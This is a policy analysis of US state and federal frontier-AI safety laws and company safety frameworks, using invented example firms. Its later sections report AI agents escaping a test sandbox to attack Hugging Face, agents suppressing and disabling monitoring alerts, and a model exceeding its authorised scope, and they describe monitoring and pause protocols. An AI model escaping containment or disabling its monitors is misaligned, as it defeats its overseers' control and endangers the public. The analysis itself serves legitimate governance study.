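New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in California. The New York bill was stricter and would have kept some models off the market. The final version, completed in March 2026, dropped that ban, and much of the remaining text matched California's law.

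### What New York passed and what it kept

New York's June 2025 bill barred a large developer from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. The ban applied regardless of what the developer had written in its framework. If Pelican and Heron both release models with weak filters, only Pelican breaks SB 53, because it promised more. Under the New York ban, the attorney general could have taken both to court.

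The word "unreasonable" was the weak point. The legislature set no numerical threshold, and neither company could have known in advance what a judge would consider unreasonable. But a public body would have made the decision.

The table compares the two versions, drawing mainly on CSIS, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

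| Point | As passed, June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million in computing, and distilled models that cost at least $5 million | Models above 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
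| Outside review | A yearly independent audit, with a published summary | The developer discloses whether it used outside assessors |
| Casualties that count | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Who oversees the law | The attorney general, who could read unredacted frameworks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Coverage now depends on a developer's revenue instead of its spending on computing. Gannet, the invented start-up that spends $5 billion on a model and earns $200 million, would have needed a framework under the June bill but does not need one now. The new text also omits the reference to distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, and an early version's protection for employees who report dangers. CSIS calls the lack of employee protection a missed opportunity, since such protection is cheap and widely accepted.

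### How the changes came about

Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it. In New York, a governor can sign a bill in return for a promise of a second one, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. Jason Loring (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker explains in *New York's RAISE Act* that the signed statute still used the compute-cost thresholds, and that lawmakers undertook to replace them, lower the penalties and create the oversight office. The original version remained law for three months, though nobody expected it to apply.

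This probably explains why accounts of the audit differ. CSIS reports that the requirement for outside review met "fierce opposition" and was missing from the signed text, but Davis Wright Tremaine's December summary lists a yearly audit. The two may be describing different parts of the same deal.

According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the governor's approval memorandum and two bills introduced afterwards set out the negotiated version. These documents show what changed but give much less information about who asked for the changes. CSIS does not name the opponents of outside review.

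New York's copying from California is easier to establish. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces, includes a model that deceives its developer "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". California's SB 53 has the same clause, and two legislatures would not arrive at that phrase independently. But the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls some of New York's other provisions a "marked departure" from California's law.

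CSIS suggests that legislators removed the clause on distilled models because they saw that it would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. A simpler explanation is that they adopted California's definitions, which have no such clause.

Hochul also had a reason to want a law that resembled an existing one. In the same month, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened the federal funding of states with "onerous" ones. Opponents of state regulation complain most about having to follow different rules in each state, and two matching laws weaken that complaint. The timing is the only evidence that this influenced her, so the connection is a guess.

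### An office, a portal and a university centre

New York's main addition is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT may adopt rules to carry out the act, whereas California's legislature gave its Department of Technology only the power to recommend new definitions.

Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027 through a portal that opened in November. The Paypers reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, although a spokesperson would not say how.

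On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. It will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit, a job California did not assign to anyone.

How much the reviews will matter depends on what DIGIT can do with them. In Braithwaite's 1982 scheme, an agency could send a company's rules back as too lax. Nothing in the announcement gives the Binghamton centre or DIGIT that power. If the centre's biologists conclude that Heron's factor of four is far too loose, they can tell DIGIT, which could try to write a rule about thresholds. Heron would answer that the act only requires it to describe its approach, so a rule fixing the number would go beyond carrying out the act. It is hard to say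 who would win. But even without the power to reject a company's rules, public criticism from a state centre would be harder to ignore than criticism from a single biologist.

### Illinois and its audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit whether the developer has complied with its safety framework, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. The act otherwise closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also stops Illinois's cities and counties from regulating AI.

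*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says 7 July, a difference with no practical effect. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, on 1 January 2028. Some summaries blur these dates by mentioning the audits together with the law's start. Latham & Watkins gives both dates, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms the later one. Illinois's audits will still start two years before the date that the Californian committee proposed in July 2025.

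The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

In this kind of audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own document. Pelican's auditor will ask for the records of the hundred hours in which outside testers attacked the filters. Heron's auditor will check that Heron ran its biology trial and that the ratio of 2.25 was below its published threshold of four, so Heron will pass. If Pelican skipped the last thirty hours of testing, it will fail, although its model is probably safer than Heron's. Auditors will find broken commitments but won't fail a company because its commitments are weak. They might, however, write in the published summary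 that a sentence such as "we may consider further measures" is impossible to check.

### Where the companies stood on audits

In 2025 the largest developers were not asking for audits. The model transparency law that Anthropic proposed that July relied on companies certifying their own compliance. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported some form of outside assessment in a federal law. OpenAI included third-party audits in a blueprint for federal legislation it published in June, and Anthropic included a role for independent evaluators in the draft bill it took to Congress in the autumn.

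The change is real, but both companies wanted a federal system to replace the states' rules in return. A developer could therefore favour audits in principle and still prefer that the Illinois audits never begin.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that OpenAI's blueprint relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors that "do not yet exist". This is a strong objection to audits that must judge how dangerous a model is. It is a weaker one to Illinois's audits, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is closer to ordinary auditing.

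### Nine texts compared

CSIS compared nine attempts to regulate frontier models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. It found four measures for developers in all nine: having a safety framework, publishing it (often with redactions), assessing their models' risks, and taking steps to reduce them.

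The list is short partly because of which nine texts were compared. A measure can be common to all nine only if it appears in the lightest of them, which CSIS identifies as the Seoul commitments (a set of company promises) and Anthropic's proposal to legislators. The common measures therefore could not go beyond what companies had already offered.

Beyond that core, the texts differ. Only Anthropic's proposal omits security measures. Illinois and the Michigan bill require outside evaluation, the EU's Code requires it with exemptions, and California, New York and the Massachusetts bill make it optional. Michigan's bill would also cover developers based on their spending. If a developer had spent $100 million on models over the past year, the bill would apply even to models that cost as little as $5 million in computing. CSIS expects that some of this may be dropped, as happened in California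 and New York.

CSIS also found that the most demanding proposals failed, while those that matched industry practice became law. The clearest failure is SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have put duties on operators of computing clusters. None of the newer state bills includes the shutdown requirement.

The finding is fair, with three qualifications. Illinois enacted its audits, so a heavier duty can pass. Legislators were also often willing to go further than the final laws suggest. California's legislature passed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, and New York's passed the ban on dangerous releases before the governor's deal removed it. In both cases, the governor limited what became law. Finally, three enacted laws are a small sample, and two of them borrowed from the first.

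### The federal drafts from Congress

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. In March 2026 the White House asked for a light national law that would pre-empt the states' laws. Much of the debate since then has been about what a federal law would offer in exchange for pre-emption.

OpenAI's June blueprint would write the content of the state laws into federal law and then override them. It also includes evaluations for severe risks and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition for selling to federal agencies. Illinois's audits would end on the day of pre-emption. If the Institute for Security and Technology is right that the assessors do not exist yet, the federal ones would not start until someone could do them.

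In the same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in the House of Representatives. It would have pre-empted state laws on developing AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how the models are used. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing them from pre-emption, and reported immediate objections.

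The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats SB 53's framework duty almost word for word, along with most of its topics. But it would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These could include measurable thresholds.

All developers above the first size limit would need a yearly compliance audit like Illinois's. For the largest developers, federally licensed private organisations would also assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill defines "adequate" as mitigating a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh that risk.

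That would be the first general standard of acceptable risk in American frontier AI law, and it is lenient. If a model had a one in a thousand chance each year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, the expected loss would be one life a year. If the model also sped up drug research enough to save ten lives a year, it would pass because its benefits outweigh its risk. Regulators in other dangerous industries tolerate an accident of that size at most once in 10,000 years, a tenth as often.

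Each assessor would propose its own tests as part of a plan, and the Under Secretary would license it only after finding the whole plan adequate. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Decisions on thresholds would thus move from the developer to a private firm that answers to an official.

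The bill would also close some of the gaps in SB 53. It covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so Gannet would need a framework. A theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Help with a "cyber weapon" would count towards catastrophic risk even when a person directs the attack. But the Under Secretary could not lower the coverage thresholds, only raise them, so covering a dangerous small model would still require an act of Congress.

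The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill narrows pre-emption to three specific functions and adds an emergency power. The post describes the bill as "a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached".

The Senate was working on its own draft. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for standards set by the government and "not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

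### The White House accord and Anthropic's bill

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The companies had not promised an external auditor at the White House in 2023. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

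In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says the bill would require safety frameworks, transparency reports, whistleblower protection and the reporting of critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would assess developers periodically. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

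The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could halt the model's development or use.

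The government would struggle to meet this bar for Pelican, because filters that fail after twenty hours of attack make harm more likely without necessarily making a disaster imminent. Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Washington had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

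Much of the resistance arose because the bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted. Democrats in Congress already largely opposed weakening those laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the dispute was about whether its own bill was strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June.

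### Hazard levels defined by government

A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would take the central decision away from companies. It is unsigned and its origin is unclear, so it is useful for its design but not as evidence of who supports it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. It is based on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic's 2023 policy also borrowed from the biosafety levels, but under that policy the company decided which level each model belonged to.

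Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, much as bank examiners do. They would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. Contractors would have to disclose known risks of AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, and those that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

The proposal would replace Pelican's factor of two and Heron's factor of four with an official threshold. It does not specify how officials would measure a model against that threshold, and the agencies would have to turn a phrase like "significant help" into a test, a problem companies have faced since 2023. Six months is very little time for that. The 27 countries that promised shared thresholds at Seoul seem never to have produced any.

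### After the midterm elections

None of these texts had become law by the end of November 2026, and bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January. The proposals, including those from companies, have kept getting stricter.

On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review it, extendable by another 30, and developers could generally release the model only if they followed the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, they could release it anyway. Trump's June order, by contrast, rules out compulsory licensing.

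Eight days later, Newsom presented an 85-page plan in Washington as a "template" for federal rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the plan calls for wider disclosure about loss of control and for checks that auditors produce accurate risk assessments rather than "regulatory theater". It also discusses whether a kill switch is feasible. Newsom had vetoed the bill that would have required one two years earlier.

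On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline that went well beyond the company's October bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists mandatory safety thresholds, government authority to block models that fail independent tests, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Critics said the outline would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would make companies suspend advanced development until regulators set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

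Democrats take control of the Senate in January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, put "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his priorities.

### Verdict on the five elements

New York and Illinois ratified the duty to have a framework. The developers they cover had published frameworks voluntarily, and California had already made that compulsory. Coverage is harder to fit into the four verdicts, because both states adopted a rule that another legislature had written. The closest verdict is again "ratified", since neither law makes any company start writing a framework. New York had set a wider rule of its own in June 2025 but later dropped it.

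New York and Illinois also required frameworks to cover the topics California had already made compulsory, but let companies decide what to say about them. The ban New York abandoned would have set a limit that applied regardless of a company's own promises. DIGIT may still use its power to make rules to narrow the companies' freedom.

The two laws differ most in how far they go beyond what companies had already committed to. New York's requirements were new, since no company had volunteered to register with a state office or submit its framework to a public centre for review. Illinois took its main addition from existing company policy. Anthropic's policy already provided for a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures. SB 315 makes a similar review compulsory for Anthropic's rivals and adds a new duty to publish the auditor's findings.

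The federal texts would change these results to very different degrees.

| Text | Substance | Force | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Severe-risk evaluations, with methods still to come | Third-party audits and a procurement gate | Overridden |
| Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, July | Officials set minimum requirements; licensed assessors judge whether safeguards are adequate | Yearly audits and an emergency power | Overridden for three functions |
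| White House accord, September | Left to companies | An external auditor, with no legal penalty | Unchanged |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Mostly left to companies, with a legal limit only at imminent catastrophe | Registered evaluators; a judge can suspend a model | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November | Government defines hazard levels and the safeguards for each | Federal examiners inside companies; liability for defence AI | Not addressed |

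The FRONTIER Act would also cover more developers by counting what a developer spends as well as what it earns. Anthropic suggested spending as one possible test in 2025, but all three states left it out of their final laws.

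## Revising, enforcing and checking frameworks under the new laws

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has barred the largest developers from abandoning their safety frameworks, but it lets them rewrite the frameworks whenever they like. Anthropic and OpenAI both revised theirs within the law's first eight months.

### What a company may change

A large developer in California must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change. The statute doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so a company could apparently justify a change just by writing that its competitors' thresholds are looser.

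Suppose Pelican's biology trial gives a ratio of 2.25, above its threshold of two. On 1 March Pelican raises the threshold to four, and on 2 March it releases the model without the stronger filters. It has until 31 March to publish the new framework. But it must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, so a careful reader might notice before then that the summary does not match the framework on the website. It is unclear whether the release breaks the law. Pelican must comply with its framework, and a court could decide that the published version applies until Pelican publishes the new one, or that the new version applies from the day Pelican adopts it.

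A company can restrict its own revisions further, because one of the ten topics in a Californian framework is how the company revisits and updates it. If Pelican's framework promised to announce any looser threshold sixty days in advance, the attorney general could enforce that promise, though the law gives Pelican no reason to make it.

The EU's Code of Practice also leaves the decision to the company, but officials find out sooner and have a standard for judging the new version.

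| Question | California's SB 53 | The EU's Code |
|---|---|---|
| How often must the company review the framework? | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |
| What must it do after a change? | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Record the reasons in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of confirming it |
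| Who approves the change? | The company | The company |
| How good must the new version be? | No minimum | "State of the art", with measurable risk tiers |
| What does the public see? | The new version, with redactions | A summary, if publication is necessary to deal with the risk |

If Pelican signed the Code and raised its threshold to four, the AI Office would have the new version and the reasons within about a week. The Office could then argue that a factor of four is not state of the art, but it couldn't stop Pelican from adopting the factor first.

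### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did, and removed the policy's best-known promise.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces Anthropic's promise to pause training to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. That version, as quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outruns the safety procedures. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

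The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. Anthropic's own commitments include a new Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, with rules on what it will publish and how it chooses outside reviewers. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic said these changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. That is partly fair, since outsiders may learn more from a report they review than from an untested promise to stop.

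Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. The argument had been developing for years, from the last-resort clause in METR's 2023 design to the clause about rivals in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, collected the criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises could be trusted. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

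The condition about a lead weakens the promise more than it may seem to. Suppose Pelican and Heron both adopt it and both reach a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. If they are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, whereas both would have paused under the old rule. The new rule can stop at most one company at a time, and only when that company judges itself clearly ahead. Anthropic could reply that the old rule would also have failed in practice, because Heron had never adopted it. That reply is good only if the rivals really are less careful, rather than waiting for someone else to go first.

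No authority had much ground to object:

- In California, Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary", so the state can probably enforce only the other document. Even if the policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It announced both on the day the policy took effect.
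- In Europe, the AI Office could have asked questions, since Anthropic had signed the Code, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August. The Code's own rule still applies to Anthropic, which may not release a model in Europe if it finds the systemic risk unacceptable.
- The Seoul commitments were the best basis for a complaint. Anthropic had promised there not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, with no exception for companies in a close race. But the commitments also allow a company to change its approach if it explains why, and no government appears to have complained publicly.

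In 2025 Anthropic argued for a transparency law partly because it would stop companies from withdrawing voluntary disclosures. SB 53 does stop that, but it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing a voluntary promise that mattered more to safety. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and 26 May, each with a marked-up comparison with the previous version. It lists no comparison for version 3.0, although one would have been of little use because that version was a complete rewrite.

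### OpenAI's two documents

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It is the company's legal framework under SB 53 and also serves as the public summary that the EU's Code calls for. The older Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy and may go beyond what the laws require.

The legal framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. It has no equally explicit commitment to halt development, but OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a halt when a model reaches the "Critical" level. If OpenAI broke that commitment, the attorney general would first have to show that the older document also counts as a framework under SB 53. He could more easily pursue a misleading statement, because the ban on those covers anything a developer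 claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The AI Office also has reason to question OpenAI's risk tiers. The Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but most depend on phrases such as "substantial capability uplift". It has none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may deal with the problem better than testing before it.

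OpenAI handles updates to its framework internally, and its legal department decides which ones are necessary. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight, and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

Two events in the summer led OpenAI to announce that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. In July, agents running on its experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Then OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging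 Face* (2026) that the rewrite was already under way.

OpenAI described new practices but no new framework text. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as the activity being monitored.

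The August pause looks like partial compliance with the promise to halt at the Critical level, which Fortune (2026) mentioned in its report on the pause, and it was stricter than anything SB 53 required. But OpenAI decided how long the pause lasted and what it covered, and it began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP. By late November it had apparently not published the rewritten framework, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two texts. SB 53 sets no deadline for publishing it, because the law's 30-day period starts when a company changes its legal framework, not when it announces that it will change a different document.

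### What a breach could cost

Suppose Pelican has a yearly worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Pelican, 3% is €600 million, so that is the maximum fine.

Pelican commits three violations. It releases a model without the filters its framework requires, it states that it has complied, and it fails to publish the report on the model.

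| Law | Calculation | Maximum | Pelican earns this in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% × 20 billion | €600 million | 11 days |
| New York, from 2027 | 1 million + 3 million + 3 million | $7 million | 3 hours |
| California | 3 × 1 million | $3 million | 80 minutes |

Pelican would have to commit 600 violations in California, or 201 in New York, for the maximum penalty to reach the European figure. Either number is possible, because SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. If each day on the market counted as a separate violation, a year's delay in adding the filters could cost Pelican $365 million, though nobody has tested that reading in court.

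The difference shrinks for smaller companies. The European minimum of €15 million equals 3% of a turnover of €500 million, so a company with that turnover faces at most fifteen times the Californian penalty for one violation, while Pelican faces 600 times as much. The EU's penalty is therefore serious for the companies that these laws mainly target because it rises with turnover.

These are maximum penalties, and regulators rarely impose them. The breaches also differ, since the Commission must show that a company breached the Act itself, not only its own framework. A company that refuses a request for information can face the European maximum too.

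### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies after the Paris summit, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

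OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report.

The first dispute under the law was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, and it is unclear which approach they would take here. If OpenAI's reading prevailed, companies would benefit from writing vaguely and explaining what they meant later. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have acted on the allegation.

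The ambiguity came up again in July. According to Fortune, the models in the Hugging Face attack reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. He named OpenAI and Anthropic in particular (Cheng, *Rob Bonta: We're Looking Very Closely at OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI.

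The lawsuit is the most important act of enforcement so far, but it does not appear to rest on SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the same two claims. California courts let plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case.

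The complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has been open about what happened.

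The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. SB 53 does little to settle this because it gives officials no power to demand the records behind a framework.

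Bonta has not publicly explained why he preferred the older laws, but the text of SB 53 suggests a reason. It provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A breach of the framework would also be difficult to prove. OpenAI's legal framework covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, but the attack came from models under test. The framework does describe running models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. The agents got out anyway, but OpenAI could argue that it had used a sandbox as described. A nuisance claim avoids this problem because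 the court asks whether OpenAI endangered the public, regardless of what the company had promised. If Bonta wins, a judge could decide how securely OpenAI must contain its models, which SB 53 leaves to OpenAI.

The law's duty to report incidents may not have applied either. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and no public account of the attack mentions any. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed an event in October that comes closer to this, in which agents it was using internally managed to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported either event to the state.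 The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027.

There appears to be no public report of the European Commission formally requesting information, opening a proceeding or imposing a fine in the first four months of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The Commission does not have to announce its requests, so this is only weak evidence that it has made none. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

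### Whether the law kept a model off the market

In late September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Safety frameworks are meant to lead to decisions like this, so it matters whether SB 53 contributed to it.

OpenAI says the decision was its own. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days after Bonta sued, the company wrote that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". OpenAI had just been accused of putting growth before safety and had good reason to present itself as careful, but its explanation also fits what it had been doing since August.

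SB 53 had some bearing on the decision. OpenAI had promised in its legal framework not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk. If its staff had judged the model's remaining risk unacceptable and its executives had released it anyway, California could have fined the company. But OpenAI defines "unacceptable", and a fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model. The state's investigation probably worried the company more. Bonta had announced it before the news broke, although he served the subpoena around the time it broke or slightly later. Only the timing supports that guess, and Hugging Face itself had given OpenAI a strong reason for caution. On the available evidence, the law did not require the decision and probably played at most a small part in it.

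### What California still has to decide

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 its global affairs team wrote that the law should go further. An expert quoted in Fortune thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

*Trust but Verify*, a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November 2026, is meant to guide officials carrying out the current law. Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing group, which had twelve other members. Several contributors changed jobs after finishing their work on the report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-led the governor's working group, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI.

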